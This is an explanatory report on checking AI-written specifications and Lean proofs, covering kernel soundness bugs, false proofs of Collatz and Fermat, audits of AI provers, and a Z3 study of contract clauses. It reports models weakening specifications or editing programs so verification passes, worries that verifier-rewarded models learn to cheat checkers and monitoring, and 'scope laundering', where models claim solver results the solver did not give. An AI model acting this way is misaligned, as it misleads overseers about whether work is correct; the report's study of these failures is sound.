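A specification that copies the code can be easier to prove, as one of the correct programs shows. The task is to count the square cells in the *n*th diamond of a sequence in which each diamond adds a layer to the one before. The program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote the same formula as the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the problem description, it defined the diamond layer by layer, as the description did. That specification was closer to what the user wanted, but the solver couldn't prove that the formula matched it. Across the three models, specifications for correct programs passed 23% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the description. Rewarding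 a model for passing the verifier will tend to favor specifications that repeat the code, and these would pass just as easily if the code were wrong.

These results imply that about a quarter of the programs that passed would be faulty if correct and faulty programs were equally common. Wang and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, and more recent models would probably do better. When the researchers let the models revise their specifications in response to the verifier's messages, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 680 to 799, although GPT-5.5's total fell from 256 to 251.

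In the same study, HoarePrompt, a method that uses no formal proof, was better than formal verification at telling correct programs from faulty ones. It has a model describe in ordinary language what is true at each point in the program and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, on a subset of the problems, it recognized 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 6.4% of the faulty ones. Verification against specifications written by the same model confirmed only 25% of the correct programs.

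### Errors that the verifier catches

Most errors in a model's specifications are less dangerous, because they make verification fail. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) covers 303 C functions that handle memory. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory each function may use, and it requires many hints to do so. Only 31.4% of the outputs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which are several generations old, passed.

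Fan and colleagues picked 50 functions that the models often got wrong and repaired 354 failed outputs by hand, recording 1,652 errors. They labelled 71% of these errors "practical", meaning that the specification was logically adequate but VeriFast needed another hint to complete the proof. For example, a model's output might omit the instruction to replace the name of a data structure with its definition. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and only 6% were logic errors.

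These percentages describe only outputs that VeriFast rejected. Fan and colleagues also looked for weakened specifications by comparing the preconditions and postconditions that the models produced with the ones they had been given. The models had weakened them in 116 of 2,727 outputs, or 4%. All but two of these outputs came from inputs that described the function's behavior in English comments. The models weakened the specification in about one in eight outputs from English inputs, compared with about one in 900 when the input already contained formal preconditions and postconditions. The two reviewers often disagreed about the English cases because the comments could be read in more than one way.

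The models also changed what the program did in 102 outputs, through small edits such as adding or removing an `if` statement. If VeriFast then accepts the result, the proof is about a different program from the one the user supplied. Comparing the two files is enough to detect this, whereas a weakened postcondition can take much longer to spot.

### Ways to check a specification

The checks that take the least computation only examine the text. The reference test of Vempaty and colleagues would catch the first version of `Max`, but not the second. It also rejects sound postconditions that don't name a predicate. According to their comparison of existing systems, *AxDafny* checks for missing postconditions, postconditions that are always true, and commands that make Dafny accept something without proof. It also uses a language model to look for other kinds of cheating.

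A statement can be true but useless. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, give the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero. This holds for every list, whether or not the program is correct. A solver can detect such a check by proving that its condition always holds. But the weak `MaxCorrect` would survive that test too, because it rules out negative results and so isn't always true.

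Exposing a weak specification takes examples of wrong answers. For VeriContest, Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They check that this program accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. The input [5, 3, 7] with the output 0 exposes the weak `MaxCorrect`, which wrongly accepts the output because 0 is at least 0.

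To generate many wrong outputs, Xie and colleagues introduced bugs into correct programs and recorded what the buggy versions returned. Where this produced too few, they altered the correct outputs directly. Half of the problems have at least 2,610 wrong outputs. The tool found 60 postconditions that were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the specifications by hand. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, but the postcondition accepted −9 and −8 as the positions.

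Post2Exe can convert about 85% of the postconditions. The rest include statements about unlimited ranges of values, which a program can't check one by one, so people have to review them. Post2Exe also can't find a fault that none of the test cases trigger.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much tests can miss. It applied several checks to 13,716 outputs for 762 Rust tasks, each with a reference specification. Tests rejected 23.6% of the outputs that Verus had accepted. Among those that passed the tests, Verus could prove that only 63.2% had a specification equivalent to the reference. The rest aren't necessarily wrong, because a failed proof doesn't show that two specifications differ. Only 42.3% of the accepted outputs passed every check on their meaning. The models and methods with the highest acceptance rates didn't consistently write the most accurate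 specifications.

In one study, a program had to return the shortest list from a collection. Its postcondition required the right length but not that the list come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would have allowed [9]. Comparing the postcondition with a reference specification exposes this error, but only if the reference is right. Wang, Jiang and colleagues singled out 61 suspicious reference specifications and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one of them, 10 of the 11 outputs that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no reference to compare with.

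Agarwal and colleagues avoided the need for a reference by using material from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can submit inputs designed to break each other's solutions. They ran the models' specifications on these inputs and the site's official tests for 581 problems. When tested only on cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex appeared to succeed on 77% of the problems. Adding cases that a specification should reject lowered the figure to 58%, so on nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted every case it should and at least one it shouldn't. The score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell only from 82% to 78%.

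These failures often had little to do with understanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong, or about 26%. A different model might be a stricter judge, since this one may have repeated its own errors. Even so, a judge that catches about three in four wrong specifications is useful where no tests exist, and it can assess statements that a program can't run. Unlike a failed test, however, it doesn't provide a concrete example of a wrong answer that anyone can confirm.

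The proofs by Claude Opus 5.5 show how much testing can confirm under good conditions. To use Lean, Serbanuta and colleagues first had to restate all 1,007 specifications, and each restatement could have introduced an error. VeriContest has thousands of test cases for nearly every problem, and running the restated specifications on these confirmed 658. The other 349 had no tests, or tests that were inconclusive or couldn't finish. Software agents compared many of these with the originals and found no mistakes, but for two groups totalling 178 specifications they checked only 20 from each. That left 138 specifications with neither a completed test nor an individual review.

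## Errors that get past the Lean proof checker

The Lean proofs by Claude Opus 5.5 depend on both their specifications and Lean itself. If Lean's kernel has a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a false statement, then an accepted proof may prove nothing. In July 2026, such a bug let through a "disproof" of a famous conjecture.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has found no exception.

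On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true.

Any statement follows from a proof of `False`, for the same reason that contradictory contract clauses let a solver certify both that the buyer may cancel and that the buyer may not. Kumar's proof therefore had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure, and the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

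Lean's developers pushed a fix for a kernel soundness bug one hour after Gopinathan reported it, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The kernel did not check one part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's ordinary front end does check that part, so a mathematician typing in a proof would never have encountered the bug. Triggering it required a metaprogram, which is code inside a Lean file that builds definitions itself. This one passed a bad definition directly to the kernel. De Moura classifies the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

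The disproof was a deliberate demonstration. Kumar used it to help launch a company that relies on Candle, a proof checker Kumar co-wrote that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Both Claude and people who read the Collatz proof could see that it was a cheat. The disproof showed that a false proof could pass the kernel, but it convinced nobody that the conjecture was false.

### Why the second kernel accepted it too

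Running a second kernel is supposed to protect against this kind of fault, but nanoda had its own bug. It checked the part of the definition that Lean's kernel skipped, but failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof passed both kernels because it put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that Lean's kernel skipped.

If false proofs arose at random, and two kernels with unrelated faults each accepted one in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. But someone who knows of a bug in each kernel can write a single false proof that exploits both bugs.

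Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar had used a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release note for the fix, advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

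A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Two kernels are less independent the more code and ideas they share.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Lean stores every proof in full so that other programs can recheck it, which uses a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He prefers a design that Robin Milner introduced half a century ago, in which the programming language prevents any code outside a small core from creating a theorem. Such a system doesn't need to store proofs, although Paulson points out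 that Isabelle, a proof assistant in this tradition, has had soundness bugs too.

A second kernel did better against the bugs found over the next few weeks. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one in that first batch. Three weeks later, nanoda missed one. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes one bug for which an OpenAI agent produced two false proofs, both of which nanoda rejected, and another for which nanoda accepted the false proof. The developers believed that lean4lean would have rejected that one. Extra kernels therefore catch most of these faults, and three are better than two. However, people searched for these bugs and built the false proofs on purpose, so Paulson's remark may still be true of proofs offered in earnest.

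### A year of kernel bugs

AI models are the main reason that so many bugs surfaced in 2026. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released the fix on July 22, three days before Kumar's proof appeared. That bug mattered less because, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a program could use it only while running in the same process as the kernel, where cruder ways to cheat already existed.

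In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls that using several checkers had worked well for many years, with very few serious bugs. Then models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people began to worry that an AI agent told to prove something difficult would find it easier to break the checker. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without an explicit request, and has seen "only publicity stunts".

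In April 2025, a reader noticed that some of the proofs published with the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were false. A participant in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion opened by Rute (2025), explains that in an old version of Lean, a failed search command could insert a `sorry` without a warning, and that the model's proofs had relied on this. Nothing suggests deliberate deception, but a developer who trains a model by rewarding whatever Lean accepts will also reward accidents like this one, and the model will then repeat them.

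### The trusted base and the checks on it

A user who relies on a Lean proof must trust both the kernel and the software that supports it. The official kernel depends on a compiler to translate it correctly, a runtime to manage its memory, and a library to handle very large numbers. One of Lean's August fixes repaired a memory fault in the runtime that an attacker could have extended into a proof of `False` on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Another required a newer version of the arithmetic library because older versions could give wrong results in rare cases. The user must also trust the operating system, the hardware, and the definitions in the theorem's statement.

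How much a user should check depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and sets out four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
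| Blue check marks in the editor | Unfinished proofs of the theorem itself, honest bugs in proof-writing tools | The imported libraries, including any gaps or extra axioms in them |
| Listing the axioms | Gaps and added assumptions anywhere behind the theorem | The honesty of the library authors |
| Rechecking the stored proof | Theorems that a program slipped in without the kernel's approval | That no code has tampered with the computer or with the meaning of the statement |
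| Comparator with several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code, a bug in some of the kernels | The reference statement, the sandbox, Comparator itself, Lean's logic, and that no false proof passes all the kernels |

**Listing axioms.** An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. If any step of the proof is missing, even in an imported file, the list includes an axiom beyond those three. This check would have exposed the false DeepSeek proofs.

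Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that Lean accepted and that is short enough to fit in a screenshot. The security firm came across the trick while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's kernel normally works through every calculation in a proof itself. To save time, a user can call `native_decide`, which runs the calculation as compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. For one operation that extracts part of a string, Lean's logical definition and the compiled code gave different answers, one empty and the other not. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

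The theorem is true, and Anthropic had already published a genuine Lean proof of 13 million lines, but the short version's reasoning was invalid. The kernel had accepted the compiler's answer only because the author had instructed it to, so this wasn't a kernel bug. The list of axioms included a fourth entry naming the native calculation. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

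Listing axioms would not have helped with the Collatz proof, which added none.

**Comparing the statement.** A Lean file can change the notation that it uses, so a theorem that looks like the Riemann Hypothesis on the screen may say something else. Comparator, a tool that Lean's developers first built for a series of AI mathematics competitions, deals with this by starting from a trusted copy. Somebody the user trusts writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement with a `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party supplies a "solution" file. As Lean's *Comparator* explains, the tool then goes through these steps:

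1. It builds both files in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which a program shouldn't be able to reach the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain data, so that no code from the solution runs during the remaining steps.
3. It confirms that the two statements match, along with every definition they use.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It replays the proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through others.

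If a user compiles the solution before running Comparator, even just to inspect it, the solution may alter the challenge file, and Comparator would then compare the proof with the wrong statement.

Comparator also can't check whether an answer filled into a blank in the challenge is the kind intended. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true with the statement "the Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to ___", where the blank is meant to be "true" or "false". A solution can fill in "the Riemann Hypothesis", prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and pass. The documentation therefore says that a person or another verifier must always check such answers.

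**Running several kernels.** The Collatz proof could pass Comparator because the fault was in the kernel that Comparator used for its last step. Lean's developers responded by running the nanoda kernel by default on Comparator's public website and tracking nanoda's updates daily. In October they added two kernels of a new sort. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be read as a true statement about sets, so it cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory contains a contradiction.

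This is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Even a correctly designed checker can also fail if the compiler or runtime mishandles it. For that reason there is also con-ron, an AI translation of con-leche into Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking procedure. De Moura points out that the same fault is very unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

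Rechecking proofs with an outside kernel takes little time for projects of ordinary size. Con-leche rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But members of the Lean community are now proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running outside kernels won't work at that size.

These bugs give little reason to doubt the major machine-checked results of 2026. Most could be triggered only by code written to do so, and the developers usually fixed them within days. When the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November, people ran con-leche and other checkers on it. The result could be false only if the proof exploited a fault in every one of those checkers.

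### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A much more common failure, which doesn't require a bug, is that the proof is valid but the statement isn't the one the reader has in mind. A weak postcondition in Dafny causes the same problem.

The Xena guide gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss but fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the statement and sooner or later someone will ask why.

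Mistakes that make a formal statement too easy to prove are particularly serious. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version in effect says that for every even number from 6 upward, there are two primes whose sum *minus* that number is zero. This would be equivalent for those numbers in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for 20, since 6 − 20 counts as 0, and for every other target, which makes the statement trivial to prove. All six kernels on Comparator's public website accepted the proof, correctly, because it proves what the file states. Of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis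 checked, 6 is the only one that equals the sum of 3 and 3.

An expert would spot this in a single line of Lean, but some statements are very long. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in mid-November Xena knew of no human who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a mistake in one of them would quite likely have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. That is decent evidence, but it would not reveal a mistake that left the theorem provable.

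Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but covers less than the paper. Among 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 for which the code doesn't state the main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI said only that some Lean code went with the paper, but a hurried reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

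#### What audits of AI proofs have found

In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu tried to measure how often such problems affect AI provers' published results. Their tool runs four checks on each result. The first lists the axioms, and the second searches the code for banned commands. The third tests the negation of the statement and looks for counterexamples, which can reveal a broken or empty problem. The fourth scores how closely the formal statement matches the English one.

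Yang and colleagues audited 635 proofs of competition-style problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B, and found few problems in the proofs themselves. None contained a `sorry`, so the gap that readers had found in other DeepSeek proofs didn't affect this set. Eleven of the Kimina proofs used `native_decide`, which relies on the compiler, so they rest on a larger trusted base than the other 624, though this doesn't make them wrong.

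On the test problems that DeepSeek's model had proved, the tool rated 15.2% of the formal statements as misaligned with the English. The tool compares sentences by similarity, which is a crude measure because a single phrase such as "at least" can change a theorem's meaning. Its overall rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found, but the tool and the experts could still disagree about which statements are misaligned.

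The audit found no proofs to check for a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. The files its developers had released as its proofs for the same benchmark contained only the problem statements, each followed by `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Benchmark designers write most of these statements, so the errors don't necessarily come from the models. *Ground False* examines 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, and finds that 104 are false and another 100 don't match the English, so more than half are unfaithful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* covers five widely used collections and lists 4,833 findings. A machine could confirm 398 of them, including counterexamples and theorems that are vacuously true. A prover's score on such a collection partly measures its ability to prove statements that differ from the intended problems.

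A model that writes its own formal statement of a problem could misstate it by assuming axioms that make the proof easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested for this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to set up their own axioms in Lean. They found no systematic gaming. Accidental mistranslation seems to be the larger problem, at least for models of that generation.

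Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between proving a theorem in Lean and checking that a particular written proof is right. A model translating a paper into Lean can repair or replace a bad step without saying so, because it only has to produce a file that Lean accepts. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written argument. Such a mismatch doesn't make the Lean theorem false, but a mathematician who borrows a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

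Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent an expert from understanding a single page.

### lean-zip: a verified program that crashed

Software adds another layer where errors can occur, because people run a verified program as well as read its proof. One example is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean. Gopinathan, who later isolated the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip in the spring of 2026 and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!).

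One of the main theorems about lean-zip is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. This is a strong guarantee, but two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip didn't create, which are the source of most attacks on compression software. The agents had also proved facts about the standard compression format and its checksums, but nothing about the part of the program that opens ZIP archives.

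Gopinathan told Claude to attack the code after removing the theorems and documentation, because signs that the code was verified might have made a model give up early. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

Four inputs crashed the program. The first fault was in the archive reader, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the reader used that number without checking it. When a 156-byte file listed a size of several exabytes, the reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

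The second fault was more serious, and it was in Lean's runtime rather than in lean-zip. When a program requested a block of memory close to the largest possible size, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and the total overflowed and wrapped around to a tiny number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and let the program write far more than that. Attackers often use faults of this type to take over a computer. The bug was present in every version of Lean up to that time, so it affected any Lean program that used the same kind of array. A fix was pending when Gopinathan published the results.

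Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. Without knowing about the proofs, it rated lean-zip among the most memory-safe programs it had analyzed. Gopinathan compares this to CompCert, a verified C compiler that researchers tested in the same way in 2011. They found no bugs in its verified optimization stages but some in its unverified front end. Verification worked in both programs, but each was described as "verified" when the proofs covered only part of it.

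### A wager on the next false proof

After the Collatz case, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post a false AI-generated Lean proof that takes at least 48 hours to expose. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it in public. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. One of the specialists has about eight years' experience in formal methods and security, and the other writes and reviews metaprograms for Mathlib. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

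One security specialist is betting that a model will get a false proof past Lean. The specialist argues that developers have reason to use Lean as a source of training rewards because it checks proofs automatically, and that models trained on automatic rewards often learn to cheat. A model that has learned to get past both Lean and a company's monitoring would probably fool many human readers too. The specialist also warns against overconfidence, because attackers have repeatedly found routes that nobody had thought to defend, including some that exploit the physics of memory chips.

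The Mathlib programmer concedes much of this, and expects more soundness bugs and a model that exploits one, but disagrees about how long the trick would go undetected. Code that tampers with Lean has to call a limited set of unusual functions, which a text search can often find. False proofs also tend to be brittle. When someone wrote out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code and fed it back to Lean, the front end rejected it immediately. Comparator also exports a proof as plain data, so investigators can analyze it in many ways without running any of the attacker's code.

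The Collatz proof itself wouldn't have won the security specialist the bet, because readers could see that it was illegitimate before Gopinathan isolated the bug on the third day. The Mathlib programmer worries more about a trick hidden in a very large proof, since models can now easily produce 100 million lines.

A false proof seems less likely to survive for long if it exploits a kernel bug than if it relies on a wrong statement. Proofs can now be checked with several kernels, two of them verified, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection that anyone can use. All 36 would accept a proof that uses a subtly wrong definition, so the only defense against that error is people who read the definitions. The Mathlib programmer admits to having given this kind of error less thought.

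## Contract clauses translated into logic

Mathematicians can usually agree on how to correct a wrong definition in a Lean file, but lawyers may not agree on the right formula for a contract clause, because contracts leave so much unstated. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models handle these gaps. They took passages from real non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), in which a company or person promises to keep another's information secret, and asked whether each passage entails a given statement.

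The passages come from an older dataset, *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), which has 607 non-disclosure agreements and 17 statements to test against each one, for example that the recipient may share some of the information with its employees. The labels record whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

### One clause under strict logic

One NDA requires the recipient to use the information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to test is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would probably say the clause supports the statement.

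Wang and colleagues applied the stricter test that an SMT solver uses. In simplified form, the input is:

```
1.  every permitted use serves the purpose of the disclosure         (the clause)
2.  some permitted use serves a purpose not stated in the agreement  (the statement, negated)
```

The correct label is "neutral" because the clause neither entails nor contradicts the statement. Suppose a company hands over drawings so that a supplier can quote for a repair, but the agreement mentions only a possible merger. Preparing the quote serves the purpose of the disclosure, but the agreement doesn't state that purpose, so the clause can be true while the statement is false. If the agreement did mention the repair, both would be true.

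The inference needs one more premise, that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. With that premise, lines 1 and 2 can't both be true, and the label changes to "entailed".

### What the relabelling showed

Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by this standard, which changed 109 of the labels (27%). Of these, 71 changed from "entailed" to "neutral" and 18 from "contradicted" to "neutral". The researchers conclude that many legally sound inferences depend on assumptions that aren't in the text.

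The other 20 changes don't fit that explanation. If a passage strictly guarantees a statement, an ordinary reader should accept the statement too, so a stricter standard can only move labels to neutral. But 14 examples went from neutral to entailed, four went from neutral to contradicted, and two switched between entailed and contradicted. Something else, such as mistakes in one of the two sets of labels, must have caused these changes and may also account for some of the 71.

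Shortening the text may account for others. Koreeda and Manning judged whole contracts, where a definition elsewhere can supply a missing premise. For example, a clause may let the recipient share information only with its "Representatives", and whether that includes outside advisers depends on how the contract defines the word. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to rely only on the given passage, and to choose "neutral" and flag the example if it depended on a missing definition. If the NDA in the worked example states the purpose of the disclosure in its opening paragraph, the whole contract entails the statement even under strict logic. The study doesn't report how many of the 71 examples are like this.

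Working from a single passage can also produce false entailments. Contracts often state a general ban and add an exception later, sometimes pages away. Koreeda and Manning checked part of their dataset for such distant exceptions and found them in 7% of the pairs of contract and statement. A solver that receives only the ban will certify a conclusion that the exception overrides.

Some of the new labels depend on what ordinary words mean. One passage covers everything a party discloses, whatever the manner of disclosure or recording. Wang and colleagues label as neutral the statement that confidential information may include verbally conveyed information, because the passage doesn't say that speaking is a form of disclosure. Few readers would dispute that speaking is a form of disclosure, and this premise has little to do with law. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and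 Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a model derived rules from the original labels, including one that treats "oral or written form" as equivalent to "verbally conveyed".

The strict standard also relies on unstated premises. The annotation guide says that "the company must disclose" entails "the company may disclose", which follows only if a contract permits everything it requires. That premise is sensible, but no contract in the example states it.

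The original labels are also unlikely to represent a lawyer's reading. In a companion proposal, *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) attribute them to legally trained annotators. But according to Koreeda and Manning, a computational linguistics researcher did the labelling with help from two workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. Paralegals reviewed the 17 statements but not the labels. *HARDEN* (2026), which uses the same dataset, interprets the "not mentioned" label as already applying to terms that a reader could supply only from customary legal knowledge. On that interpretation, some of the changes to neutral correct errors in the original labels.

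The new labels weren't easy to assign either. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on 81.0% of the examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.627. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 49% agreement. A logician settled the disagreements, most of which were over whether a statement was entailed or neutral. Even if the logician always sided with one of the two annotators, they would match the final labels only about 90% of the time on average.

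### Comparing the models with the solver

Wang and colleagues then enlarged the set to 610 examples by rewriting some of the neutral statements so that the passage settled them. For instance, they replaced "verbally conveyed information" with "recorded information", which the passage mentions explicitly. They tested five language models on the enlarged set and compared three main methods:

1. **Direct answer.** The model reads the annotation guide, the passage and the statement, and chooses a label.
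2. **Model reasons over logic.** The model translates the passage and the statement into first-order logic. A further prompt asks it to run the solver on the translation and report the label.
3. **Z3 runs the translation.** The researchers run the model's translation through the solver Z3, which determines the label.

The model picks out the relevant clauses, gives phrases with the same meaning the same name, and writes the formulas. If the solver code fails, the model receives the error message and has up to three attempts to fix the code. The researchers mark the code as invalid if it still doesn't run or if the premises contradict each other.

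| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over logic | Z3 runs the translation | Invalid code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

The first three columns show accuracy on the new labels. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%, and Z3 did no better with the translations of three models.

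Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but it did so only for Claude, Qwen and Llama. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better when they answered directly. When the models received the instructions for the logic method but only had to give a label, all five did worse than with the plain annotation guide, and Claude fell to 53.2%.

The results for Z3 partly reflect code that didn't run, which seems to count as a wrong answer. Counting only the cases with valid code, Z3's accuracy is about 64% for GPT-OSS, close to the 65.3% the model reached by reasoning over its own formulas. For DeepSeek, Z3's accuracy rises from 45.3% to about 59%. These figures may be slightly high, since passages that yield working code are probably easier.

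Claude's result for Z3 is uncertain because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives an accuracy of 74.5%, which means 25.5% of the answers were wrong, but the error types listed in the other add up to only 12.0%. Since Claude had no invalid code, the second table implies an accuracy of 88%, which would put Z3 ahead of Claude's own reasoning. The finding that the less faithful method scored higher is therefore uncertain for Claude, the strongest of the five models. It holds for the other four, though by a small margin for GPT-OSS.

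Z3's effect on the type of error is clearer. When Claude answered directly, it labelled neutral examples as entailed in 20.3% of all cases and entailed examples as neutral in 2.5%. With Z3, these figures were 3.9% and 5.4%. For Llama, the weakest model, the first type of error fell from 30.4% to 11.3%, while the second rose from 4.2% to 27.3%. Models that answer directly tend to fill gaps with assumptions, even though the annotation guide in their prompt forbids this. The solver can't add assumptions, so it returns "neutral" whenever the translation lacks a necessary premise, even if the passage contains that premise and the model failed to translate it. Neither method often confused entailment with contradiction.

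The models are now old, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 on June 30, 2026. Newer models would probably write better formulas and fewer broken programs. The dataset is also narrow, with one type of contract and only 17 original statements. The label totals in the paper add up to 500, which matches neither the 400 relabelled examples nor the full 610. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about current models, but newer models will encounter the same gaps in the contracts.

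### Reporting a result that the solver didn't produce

In the second method, the prompt asked the model to run the solver. Wang and colleagues compared the model's reported label with the one Z3 returned for the same formulas. Sometimes the model reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when Z3 returned "neutral". The researchers call this "scope laundering", because the model reasons informally but presents its answer as the result of a formal procedure. The rate of scope laundering ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen.

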